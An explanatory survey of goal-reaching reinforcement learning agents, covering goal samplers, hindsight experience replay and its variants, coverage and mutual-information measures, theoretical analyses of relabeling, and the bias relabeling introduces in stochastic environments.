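# How goal selection and hindsight relabeling shape state coverage in goal-reaching agents

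## How goal-reaching agents are trained and where their goals come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program controlling a simulated or physical body, learns how to behave by trial and error (see Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996). At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a box on a table, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect from then on, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. Most of the algorithms discussed here also learn a value function, which estimates that future total. The most common form is the Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives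 the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

A standard agent has one reward function and learns one task. A goal-reaching agent learns to reach any goal a user might name, so it needs goals to practise on before a user names any. A rule called the goal sampler picks these practice goals. A second rule, hindsight relabeling, replaces the goal the agent was pursuing in stored experience with another, usually one it actually reached. Together, these rules influence which states the agent visits and which it learns to reach reliably.

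### One policy for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs and chooses actions to reach that goal. The idea goes back to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which introduced an algorithm for goals that change over time, as a delivery robot's do. The method, restated in Kaelbling's companion paper *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, uses a table DG(s, a, g) of the estimated number of steps from state s to goal g when the agent's first action is a. The agent tends to take the action with the smallest entry. Each pair of starting and goal states needs an entry for every action, so a world with a thousand states and four actions needs four million entries.

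In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced such tables with a single learned function of state and goal, typically a neural network. Learning about one goal can then help with similar goals. In one test, they trained the network on the correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the resulting policy could reach goals in the fourth. They deliberately set aside the question of where goals come from, and mostly considered the simple case in which every goal is a state.

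A goal can leave out parts of the state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a test that a state either passes or fails, and assumes a known function that maps each state to a goal that the state satisfies. In its robot-arm tasks, the state includes the arm's joint angles and velocities as well as the object's position, rotation and velocity, but the goal specifies only the object's position, within a fixed tolerance. The goal space (the set of possible goals) is therefore much smaller than the state space, and an agent could spread its goals evenly over the table while the arm used only a few postures.

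In some sets of goals, one state can satisfy several goals at once, so the usual assumption that each state achieves a single goal doesn't hold. For example, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, built a set of 512 such goals for the game Craftax, including holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace.

Goal-reaching agents usually receive a sparse reward of −1 on every step at which they have not reached the goal, and 0 when they have. Nobody has to design a reward that guides the agent along the way, but a failed attempt receives −1 at every step whether the agent came close or went nowhere. *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MEGA goal sampler, points out that the chance of reaching a goal through random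 actions falls exponentially with the number of steps needed to get there.

### Why experience gathered for one goal serves another

Matthews and colleagues give the example of someone who passes the dentist while walking to the supermarket. That person has learned a route to the dentist, even though they were not trying to go there.

The goal is an input to the policy, so it affects which actions the agent takes, but it is not an input to the environment. Once the agent has taken action a in state s, the probability of each next state s′ is the same whatever goal the agent was pursuing. A stored transition (s, a, s′) is therefore a fair sample of the environment's dynamics, and the training program can attach any goal to it if it can compute the reward that goal would have given.

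The learning algorithm must also tolerate such data. Under a different goal the agent would often have chosen different actions, so relabeled experience does not show what the policy would do if someone commanded the new goal. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, including an older version of the same policy. Such algorithms usually keep past transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it. Q-learning is the standard example. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, write out Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal from every transition in its Q-learning form. For all goals g at once:

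Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r(s, a, g) + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b, g) ]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The bracket adds the immediate reward under goal g to the discounted value of the best next action b, and the update moves the old estimate a little towards that sum. The update does not include the goal the agent was pursuing at the time.

When values are stored in a table and learning rates are suitable, the values for all goals converge to the correct ones, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Relabeling does not help meet this condition, because it only attaches new goals to transitions that the agent has already experienced. If the agent never enters a room, the buffer contains no transitions from that room to relabel. The choice of practice goals therefore matters even for a learner that could in principle learn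 about every goal from any transition.

Within those limits, updating all goals greatly reduces the data an agent needs. Kaelbling reported that it let an agent learn to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. Veeriah and colleagues tested a neural-network version in a gridworld with two rooms, a door and a movable block, where each of the 5,728 possible images was a potential goal. Their agent learned to reach all of them in about 3 million steps. A comparison agent with the same network and the same number of updates, which learned only about its current goal, made almost no progress. The choice of practice goals made less difference in this gridworld. Agents that picked goals at random from images already seen mastered all the goals at about the same point as agents that picked the goals on which they were learning fastest, though the second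 group was ahead earlier in training. I would not assume this holds in larger worlds, because in the bigger mazes that Pitis and colleagues used, the choice of goals determined whether the agent made progress.

Updating on every goal also takes a lot of computation. Matthews and colleagues found that plain relabeling with all 512 Craftax goals was 264 times slower than their own method, which computes values for the whole set in one pass. When goals are positions in continuous space, they can't all be listed. Most systems therefore attach one or a few goals to each transition and need a rule for choosing them.

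### Select, act, relabel

Pitis and colleagues describe ten goal-reaching methods as variants of one loop:

1. Select. The goal sampler picks a goal for the coming episode.
2. Act. The agent follows its current policy with that goal as input, plus some random noise so that it tries new things. The program stores each transition in the replay buffer with its reward and the goal.
3. Relabel and update. The program draws a batch of transitions from the buffer, replaces some of their goals, recomputes the rewards and uses the result to improve the policy and the Q-function.

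Hindsight experience replay takes its practice goals from the environment and introduces a new relabeling step, while MEGA mainly changes how practice goals are selected. Methods that learn from images often replace the −1 or 0 reward with a learned measure of distance.

Four distributions of goals run through this loop, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

| Goals | What they are | What sets them |
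|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The goals that the agent pursues while collecting data | The select step |
| Achieved | The goals that visited states satisfy, whatever the agent was pursuing | The act step: the policy, its noise and the environment |
| Training | The goals attached to stored experience at the moment of an update | The relabel step |
| Desired | The goals of the eventual test, where there is one | The designer or user, outside the loop |

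The MEGA paper calls the proposed goals "behavioural". Achieved goals can mean those the current policy reaches or all those recorded in the buffer. The distribution of goals in the buffer changes slowly and is weighted towards the area where episodes begin.

One of the paper's test environments shows how much the four kinds of goals can differ. A point starts in the bottom left corner of a maze, and all the desired goals lie in the top right. If the sampler proposes desired goals from the start of training, the proposed goals lie in the top right and the achieved goals in the bottom left, because an untrained policy cannot get across. Many samplers avoid this by drawing proposals from goals the agent has already achieved. This creates a feedback loop in which the goals the agent has reached shape the ones it attempts next. The training goals can mix the other three kinds. For this maze,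 Pitis and colleagues left 10 percent of each batch unchanged on average, relabeled about 40 percent with goals achieved later in the same episode, and relabeled another 30 percent with desired goals. The rest was split evenly between past achieved and past proposed goals.

Changing the training goals affects exploration much less than changing the proposed goals. Pitis and colleagues tested an existing technique that replays rare experience more often, which evens out the training goals without changing the proposed ones. Adding it to a hindsight experience replay agent brought some success at lifting a block high above a table but did not help in the maze. Rebalancing the replay buffer does influence later behaviour through the policy it trains, but the agent still needs the network to generalise across any region it has never visited.

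### Coverage, success and control

Comparing samplers requires some way to measure how spread out the goals are and how well the agent obeys them. Two quantities from information theory do most of this work, and Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out both. The entropy of a random variable X is the average amount of information needed to determine its value:

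H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely and zero when one value is certain. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric and is zero when the two variables are independent.

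If an agent in a building with four rooms is given one of them as its goal, each equally likely, the entropy of the goal is 2 bits. If the agent always reaches its goal, the final room identifies the goal exactly, and the mutual information between the two is 2 bits. If the policy ignores the goal, the final room carries no information about it, and the mutual information is 0.

A few more policies in the same building separate three things that are easy to run together.

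| Policy | Entropy of final room | Average goal success | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the commanded room | 2 bits | 100% | 2 bits |
| Ignores the command, picks a room at random | 2 bits | 25% | 0 bits |
| Ignores the command, always goes to A | 0 bits | 25% | 0 bits |
| Obeys A and B, goes to A when told C or D | 0.81 bits | 50% | 0.81 bits |
| Always goes to the next room along (B for A, A for D) | 2 bits | 0% | 2 bits |

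State coverage is how widely and evenly the visited states spread over the reachable ones. The first column measures it for this toy case, where a policy that wanders at random scores as well as one that always reaches the commanded goal. Average goal success is the probability of reaching a goal, averaged over all feasible goals. The paper on GoalGAN, a sampler that proposes goals of intermediate difficulty, calls this quantity "coverage", but it is different from state coverage. Control is how far the commanded goal determines where the agent ends up, measured by the mutual information between the two. The last policy in the table has full control in this sense but never reaches the commanded goal. Skew-Fit, a sampler that spreads its goals evenly over reached states, starts from a mutual-information objective of this kind. The maximum mutual information over all command distributions is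 called empowerment.

Success rates also depend heavily on which goals are averaged, and a high rate on self-chosen goals can be a sign of poor coverage. Pitis and colleagues recorded how often each agent reached its own practice goals at least once in an episode. An agent whose goals were sampled evenly from those it had already achieved stayed close to 100 percent, even in a task that involves stacking two blocks. An agent trained with MEGA, which seeks out rarely reached goals, stayed around 50 percent in the robot-arm tasks. They attribute the difference to the first agent exploring less of the goal space in the same time, which gave it longer to practise the part it already knew.

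A goal sampler can increase coverage even if its rule has no term for coverage. One such rule proposes goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always. As nearby goals become easy, the sampler drops them and proposes goals further away. Pitis and colleagues tested this type of sampler with a four-legged robot in a U-shaped corridor, where it raised the entropy of achieved goals enough to solve the task. They attribute this to the shape of the corridor, which offers only one way to go further. In a branching maze, the same rule drove the agent deep in some directions but skipped easier nearby goals that could have opened new paths.

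Each sampler thus has an implied objective, the quantity it tends to increase in practice, regardless of what its designers specified. Identifying this objective requires knowing both the algorithm and the environment. It is harder to determine how much of this tendency remains in the trained policy, because the sampler is part of the training program and a user supplies the goals once training ends. With a sparse reward, the policy's training signal indicated only whether the agent had reached its goal.

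## Hindsight experience replay (HER)

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced hindsight experience replay (HER) to help agents with sparse rewards learn from their many failed episodes early in training. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from them how to hit that spot.

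### The algorithm

HER works with any off-policy learning algorithm, as long as the program can compute the reward for any goal and tell which goal a state satisfies. Training repeats these steps:

1. The environment supplies a goal g and a starting state.
2. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, following its policy for g with some noise added.
3. The program stores each transition with g and the reward that g gives.
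4. The program picks one or more extra goals g′, usually from the states that the episode reached. For each of them it stores a copy of the transition, with g′ in place of g and the reward recomputed.
5. The learning algorithm draws batches from the replay buffer and updates the Q-function and the policy as usual.

Suppose the goal is to push a box 20 cm to the right, and the arm knocks it 8 cm to the left. Under the original goal, every transition earns −1. If the extra goal is the box's final position, the copies earn 0 once the box is within tolerance of it. The Q-function can then start to learn which actions move a box there. An episode in which the arm never touches the box is much less useful, because the box ends where it started and every copy earns 0 whatever the arm did.

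Some implementations rewrite the goal with some probability when they draw a transition from the buffer, instead of storing relabeled copies. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the method this way. Storing four relabeled copies of each original transition corresponds to a probability of 80 percent, which *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) gives as the usual setting.

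### Which goals to attach

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing the extra goals. They tested them on three robot-arm tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it in the air. In every strategy except the first, k is the number of extra goals per transition.

| Strategy | Source of the extra goals | Tasks solved almost perfectly |
|---|---|---|
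| Final | The last state of the episode | Pushing, pick-and-place |
| Future | k random states from later in the same episode | All three |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode | Pushing, pick-and-place |
| Random | k random states from the whole of training so far | None consistently |

The "future" strategy did best with k at 4 or 8. Performance fell above 8, which *Hindsight Experience Replay* attributes to the small share of transitions that still carried their original goal. That share is one in five at k = 4 and one in nine at k = 8.

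The ranking makes sense because the strategies differ in how the stored action relates to the attached goal. Under "future", the agent always reached the goal after the action. Under "episode", many of the goals come from before the action, so the action may have moved the agent away from the goal. Under "random", the goal may be unrelated to the episode. The "future" strategy has become the standard form of HER, but it selects for actions that happened to lead to the goal, which can bias what the policy learns.

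### The 2017 experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a toy problem. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting string into a random target string. They trained the agent with DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-function. DQN alone solved the problem only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible states. With HER, it easily solved the problem up to 50 bits, or about 10^15 states.

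No agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of 10^15 states, so the network must have generalised to targets it had never seen. HER achieved this by relabeling, which supplied the missing examples of success, rather than by widening state coverage. The visited states were already diverse because the starting strings were random, and the paper points out that rewarding an agent for visiting new states would not have helped. Bit-flipping is an unusually favourable case for generalisation, since the same rule (flip a bit that differs from the target) works for every state and target.

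The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions that trains one network as the policy and another as the Q-function. Episodes lasted 50 steps and counted as successes if the object ended close enough to its target.

| Task | Where the goals lay | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|
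| Pushing, with the gripper locked | On the table, in the same 30 cm square as the box's starting positions | 7 cm |
| Sliding a puck | In a 60 cm square centred 40 cm from the gripper; the arm has to hit the puck towards targets it cannot reach | 20 cm |
| Pick-and-place | Above the same 30 cm square, at a height of 10 to 45 cm | 7 cm |

In results averaged over five training runs, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. DDPG with a bonus for rarely visited states made some progress on sliding but failed on the other two. DDPG with HER and the "future" strategy solved all three almost perfectly.

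For the pick-and-place task, the researchers recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from it. At first, they could not train a successful policy without this. They later found that training also worked without the recorded state if some goals were on the table and others in the air.

HER also did much better than DDPG alone when the goal was the same in every episode. Learning was faster with varied goals, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when only one matters. A conference reviewer objected that the success rates for single-goal and varied-goal training referred to different goals, and that the single goal might have been a hard one.

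The other comparison replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the distance between object and target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with these rewards, and some agents learned not to touch the box because a push in the wrong direction reduced their reward. Another reviewer noted that the paper had not tried potential-based shaping, an established way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. This reviewer also suspected that much of HER's power came from the designers' choice of what counts as a goal, which is a fair point about these tasks because their goals direct learning towards moving the object.

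The team also ran a pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5, though five trials are too few to estimate a success rate.

### The implicit curriculum

The goals in HER's training batches tend to form a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts easy and gets harder, even though HER has no component that measures difficulty. An untrained arm nudges the box a few centimetres, so the first relabeled goals lie a few centimetres from the box's starting position. The policy learns to reach them. When the environment then supplies a goal 20 cm away, the network generalises from the short pushes and moves the box further than before, though perhaps not far enough. The new positions then become relabeled goals.

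This process can expand the range of states the agent reaches, which is why *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) describes HER as primarily an exploration algorithm. The paper also notes that HER can only learn about goals along paths the agent has taken, and that those paths cover a smaller fraction of the possible goals as the state space grows. The bit-flipping example shows that a network can sometimes generalize to unvisited goals, depending on how similar they are to the visited ones.

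The curriculum also isn't directed toward the desired goals. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, illustrate this with a pushing task in which all the desired goals lie far from the box's starting position. The relabeled goals cluster around the start, and practicing them may do little to help the agent reach the desired ones. The relabeled goals get harder only if the achieved goals keep spreading, and relabeling alone cannot make them spread.

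### How a HER agent reaches new states

HER leaves the choice of goals to the environment, so its agent can reach new states in two ways. The first is through noise in its actions. In the 2017 robot experiments, the arm took a completely random action 20 percent of the time and otherwise took the policy's action with a small random disturbance added. The second is through generalisation, when the policy's response to an unfamiliar goal happens to take the agent to a new state.

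Pitis and colleagues tested HER on the box-lifting task by training an agent on goals at increasing heights, with three training runs for each range of heights. As the required height rose, the agent could no longer solve the task in a reasonable time. In the same test, OMEGA, a version of MEGA that shifts to the desired goals later in training, succeeded at all the heights. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and relabeled their experience, so the choice of proposed goals most likely explains the difference.

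If the box never leaves the table, every relabeled goal is at table height, so the agent must grasp and raise the box by accident before relabeling can give it an example of lifting to learn from. High goals require a longer accidental lift than low ones, or a network that can extrapolate from small lifts to large ones.

The standard benchmark version of pick-and-place avoids this problem. Half of its goals lie on the table and the other half are at heights between 0 and 45 cm. According to Pitis and colleagues, its designers chose this mix so that a plain HER agent could solve the task. When Pitis and colleagues moved all the goals to between 20 and 45 cm, the HER agent failed. The two remedies found in 2017 fit the same explanation. Starting with the box in the gripper puts lifted positions into the buffer directly, and adding goals on the table gives the agent some goals it can achieve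 from the beginning. Both remedies change the conditions under which the agent collects data, which HER itself does not change.

HER can do well without such help when the environment already supplies goals at many distances. In a small maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Pitis and colleagues drew the proposed goals from a grid covering the whole maze, and the HER agent solved it. The agent practiced on nearby goals, which prepared it for distant ones. HER fails when there is a gap between the agent's starting states and the goals it has to reach.

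Ren and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing only the proposed goals. Their method, Hindsight Goal Generation, keeps HER's relabeling and DDPG's updates, but selects a set of practice goals T from the states already achieved. It looks for the set that maximises

V(T) − L · D(T, T*)

Here V(T) is the agent's expected value on the practice goals, so the first term favours goals it can already reach. D(T, T*) is the distance between the practice goals and the desired goals T*, measured by how far one set would have to move to match the other. L sets the balance between the two terms. If the policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance between goals, the expression is a lower bound on the value for the desired goals. The method also takes at most one goal from each past episode, so the practice goals do not all come from the same path.

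On a range of simulated manipulation tasks, this agent needed substantially less experience than DDPG with HER, which supports the view that the proposed goals were limiting HER. However, the method needs to know the desired goals in advance, and it measures progress towards them by straight-line distance, which can mislead an agent when a wall is in the way. Another remedy, which does not require a known target, is to propose goals at the frontier of what the agent has reached.

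### HER in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers would now train a goal-reaching agent on sparse rewards without some form of relabeling, so the 2017 comparisons are mainly of historical interest. Matthews and colleagues call HER the ubiquitous method for binary goal rewards. HER is also a standard baseline. For example, *MEMENTO* (2026), which evolves robot control programs, compares against HER with the "future" strategy on block stacking.

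Much recent work tries to extract more from the relabeled data. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the policy's training objective. The first, self-imitation, raises the probability of the action the agent took on the way to a relabeled goal. The second applies to the original goal. The method samples several goals that the episode visited, computes which actions a slightly older copy of the policy would take to reach each of them, and pulls the policy for the original goal towards the average of those actions. The idea is that a place the agent knows how to reach may be a useful stop on the way to a goal it can't yet reach.

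GCHR builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm similar to DDPG but with a randomised policy. The paper reports these mean success rates over five training runs:

| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: reach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm: push | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Robot arm: pick-and-place | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Robot hand: reach | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

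The table is better read as a measure of learning speed, because these cannot be final success rates. Elsewhere in the paper, GCHR reaches 99.5 percent on pushing after training, and HER alone solved a very similar task in 2017. Another comparison in the paper suggests that GCHR has a smaller advantage. To reach a 45 percent success rate on pushing, DDPG with HER needed over 6,000 training samples and GCHR needed about 4,000, making GCHR roughly 1.5 times as efficient. GCHR's success rates were lower and varied more between runs on the hardest tasks, such as rotating a block about several axes with a robot hand.

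GCHR still takes its practice goals from the environment and has no explicit exploration mechanism. Even so, Lei and colleagues show its episodes in an ant maze ending in the far corner, where the desired goals lay, while episodes from the comparison methods did not get there. The second term may explain this, because it makes the agent's response to a distant goal resemble its responses to places it has already reached. The agent may therefore travel to the edge of familiar territory instead of acting more or less arbitrarily. The evidence for this is a single plot of where episodes ended, and showing how large a gap the method can cross would require a test like the box-lifting one.

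Other researchers change which experience the agent replays. *ACDC* (2026) scores past episodes for diversity and quality and shifts the balance between the two as the success rate changes. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adapts HER to goals written as logical statements, so a relabeled goal can be a set of facts that became true instead of a complete state.

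HER's benefit varies widely between environments. In the game Craftax, Matthews and colleagues added HER to PQN, a recent relative of DQN, using the best of several replay strategies they tried. On a simplified version of the game with 136 goals, HER improved PQN enough to beat the basic form of their own all-goals method. On the full game with 512 goals, HER helped only marginally, and the all-goals method did much better. One likely reason is that relabeling each transition with only a few goals misses more of a larger goal set. In the larger of two ant mazes, SAC with HER performed about as well as the all-goals method.

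Researchers have also extended relabeling to tasks described in words. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) cites AgentHER, which relabels language-model agents' failed multi-step attempts with goals that those attempts did achieve. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. When the policy fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task the policy did accomplish and trains on the relabeled attempt, so that progress can carry over to the original task.

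## What relabeling trains the policy to do

HER's relabeling step determines which goals the policy practises on most. For the "future" strategy, a short derivation gives the weight of each goal. Relabeling concentrates practice on states the agent already visits and does not reward it for reaching new ones.

### The training goals under the "future" strategy

Take a stored transition in which the agent took action a in state s. The "future" strategy picks one of the later states in that episode at random and attaches the goal that this state satisfies. Across the whole replay buffer, a relabeled example with state s, action a and goal g therefore turns up with probability

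p(s, a, g) = ρ(s, a) · p⁺(g | s, a)

Here ρ(s, a) is the share of stored transitions in which the agent took action a in state s, and p⁺(g | s, a) is the probability that a randomly chosen later state satisfied g. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) describes relabeled data with the same product, but uses the discount factor to give distant future states less weight.

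Suppose 100 episodes start at the entrance to a building, and the only goals are its rooms. The agent goes to room A and stays there in 90 episodes, goes to room B in 10, and never finds room C. For a transition at the entrance, 90 percent of the relabeled goals will be room A, 10 percent will be room B and none will be room C. HER keeps the original goal on one example in k + 1, so room C still appears in training if the environment proposes it, but only in examples where the agent fails to reach it.

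Both factors in the formula describe past behaviour. A goal gains weight when the agent reaches it more often, and rarity adds no weight. Relabeling doesn't confine the agent to states it has already visited, either. If noise or a new set of proposed goals takes the agent further, the states it reaches become training goals.

When the program stores values in a table, these weights only affect how soon each value becomes accurate. A neural network shares its parameters across goals, so it tends to fit the common ones better.

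The "future" strategy also favours states that come late in an episode. In an episode of four steps, the last state is a possible label for all four transitions, while the first state after the start is a possible label for only one. If each transition gets one label, the four states after the start receive about 6, 15, 27 and 52 percent of the labels, in order. For an agent that travels outward from its starting point, this shifts practice away from the start. But the shift depends on how late the agent reaches a state, not how rarely it visits that state. If most episodes end against the same wall, the policy practises reaching that wall often.

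### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

Relabeling began as a heuristic, and researchers later looked for an objective that would justify it. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) start by asking which task a past episode would have been best for. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this kind of problem by inferring, from observed behaviour, the reward function that the behaviour was meant to maximise.

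They use a version which assumes that the probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) grows exponentially with its total reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a trajectory τ belongs to a task ψ:

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp[ R(τ, ψ) − log Z(ψ) ]

Here p(ψ) is the prior probability of the task and R(τ, ψ) is the total reward the trajectory earns on it. The partition function Z(ψ) adds up the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the environment makes them, so it is large when high rewards are easy to get. Subtracting its logarithm keeps easy tasks from being assigned to every trajectory. Suppose a trajectory earns 10 on an easy task with log Z = 15, and 4 on a hard task with log Z = 5. Labeling by reward alone would pick the easy task. Subtracting log Z gives −5 for the easy task and −1 for the hard one, which favours the hard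 task by about 55 to 1 if both have equal prior probability.

Goal relabeling is the special case in which the reward is minus infinity if the episode's final state is not the goal, and 0 otherwise. Every goal except the final state then has probability zero, so the final state is the best label and the difficulty correction has no effect. This result matches HER's "final" strategy, but the reward is odd because it ignores how long the agent took and is minus infinity even for a near miss. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely care about this measure of success.

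They also prove that relabeling helps, in a specific sense. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The proof uses the divergence between the agent's distribution over tasks and trajectories and that of an ideal agent. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Relabeling by inverse reinforcement learning never increases it, and reduces it by at least the average divergence between the old labels and the inferred ones. Relabeling changes nothing for an agent that already behaves ideally.

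This guarantee does not extend to coverage. The divergence splits into two parts:

D(q(τ, ψ) ‖ p(τ, ψ)) = D(q(τ) ‖ p(τ)) + average over τ of D(q(ψ | τ) ‖ p(ψ | τ))

The last part measures how badly the labels fit the trajectories, and ideal relabeling reduces it to zero. Relabeling does not change the part before it, which measures how far the trajectories are from those of the ideal agent. For example, if an ideal agent would visit four rooms and the buffer contains visits to only two, even perfect labels cannot add visits to the other two.

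### Relabeling as imitation

Zhang and Stadie treat each relabeled episode as a demonstration, often an inefficient one, of how to reach the place where it ended. Their objective has two terms. The first is a divergence between the combinations of state, action and goal that the policy produces and those in the relabeled data, so reducing it makes the policy imitate the data. The second is the expected number of steps to the goal. They show that Q-learning with HER's reward of −1 or 0 minimises a special case of this kind of objective.

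The second term matters because an agent's own demonstrations are often inefficient. Suppose an agent wanders for eight steps and ends up somewhere it could have reached in two. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, raises the probability of every recorded action, so it copies the detour. Q-learning estimates how good each action is, and it can combine efficient pieces of different episodes into a route that no single episode followed. In Zhang and Stadie's derivation, Q-learning directly raises an action's value only for reaching the next state, which is one step away and so has no shorter route.

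The comparison of the two approaches used five simulated tasks with discrete actions, with five training runs each. The table gives mean success rates in percent.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | HER, reward −1/0 | HER, reward 0/1 | HER plus cloning of all actions | HER plus selective cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 78.3 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 96.3 |
| Lunar lander | 50.0 | 50.8 | 39.3 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
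| Pushing a puck | 44.7 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Opening a door | 19.1 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
| Turning a valve | 16.8 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 27.9 |

Q-learning has the higher mean on every task, but the gap is large only on the door task. On the lander and valve tasks, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding behaviour cloning to HER lowered its success rate on all five tasks, while cloning only some actions raised it. The selective version copies an action only when the Q-function estimates that it brings the agent closer to the goal by some minimum amount. Relabeled experience therefore seems more useful for learning what actions lead to than for copying indiscriminately.

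In theory, the choice between rewards of −1/0 and 0/1 should not matter if the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. The 0/1 reward then adds the same constant, 1/(1 − γ), to every value (50 when γ = 0.98), so the best policy stays the same. The two rewards gave mixed results on these five tasks, but on a set of robot-arm tasks with continuous actions, Zhang and Stadie found that learning succeeded only with −1/0. They argue that −1/0 gives the values a clear meaning as a count of steps, and that the constant added by 0/1 is large enough to make learning diverge. This looks more like a problem of numerical stability than a difference in which policy is best under each reward.

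A third reward design does train the policy to do something different. It fixes the value at 1 as soon as the agent reaches the goal, regardless of what happens afterwards. The policy therefore gains nothing by staying at the goal, and an arm that knocks a box through the target scores as well as one that leaves it there. This design also did worse than the −1/0 reward on the robot-arm tasks.

Zhang and Stadie leave exploration to future work, but one of their measurements suggests why it matters. They tracked the share of episodes in which the achieved goal at the end differed from the one at the start, for instance because the arm had moved the object. This share often rose before the success rate did. Most of the useful training signal comes from such changes, and the agent has to produce them before relabeling can use them.

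### When the outcome depends on chance

Relabeling relies on a stored transition being a fair sample of how the environment behaves, whatever goal the agent was pursuing. This holds for goals chosen before the action, but a hindsight goal comes from what happened afterward, so knowing the goal reveals something about the outcome.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise traps the agent for the rest of the episode. Action B always reaches the goal in three steps. The reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value of A is 0.1, and the true value of B is 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent should choose B.

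Now suppose the training data contain only achieved goals. The program labels a transition with the goal when A works and with the trap when A fails. Every example of A labeled with the goal is therefore a success, so the learned value of A is 1. The agent then chooses A, which fails nine times out of ten.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the size of this distortion. Leaving out the original goal and the number of steps remaining, their result is

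P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

The left side is how often next state s′ appears in data labeled with g. P(g | s′) is the chance that relabeling picks g once the agent is in s′, and P(g | s, a) is that chance before the outcome is known. When A succeeds, the formula gives 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. When an action has only one possible outcome, as B does here, the fraction P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a) equals 1, so there is no distortion. HER is therefore unbiased in deterministic environments.

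Replaying some transitions with their original goals puts the failures back into the training data. The next table shows how many examples of A are labeled with the goal if the agent tries A 100 times and the outcomes match the odds exactly. As before, k is the number of relabeled copies per transition.

| Training data | Successes | Failures | Learned value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeled copies only, k = 4 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
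| Originals included, k = 4 | 50 | 90 | 0.36 |
| Originals included, k = 8 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| Originals included, k = 4, goal proposed in one episode out of ten | 41 | 9 | 0.82 |

When originals are included and the goal is proposed in every episode, the value of A is still too high, but it falls below 0.81 and the agent correctly chooses B. The last row assumes that the environment proposes ten goals equally often and that the agent tries A equally often under each. Relabeling collects successes from all 100 attempts, but failures count only in the ten attempts for this goal. The value of A rises to 0.82, and the agent prefers A again. Practising many goals usually helps HER, but here it makes the bias worse.

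Schramm and colleagues prove a more favourable result for a Q-function that takes two goals as input, the one the policy was following and the one that determines the reward. In a continuous goal space, a hindsight goal almost never exactly matches the original. When the two inputs are equal, the data therefore come only from original goals, and the learning target is unbiased. The network may still give biased estimates because it generalises from nearby relabeled examples, and Schramm and colleagues warn that removing this error could take an unacceptable amount of data.

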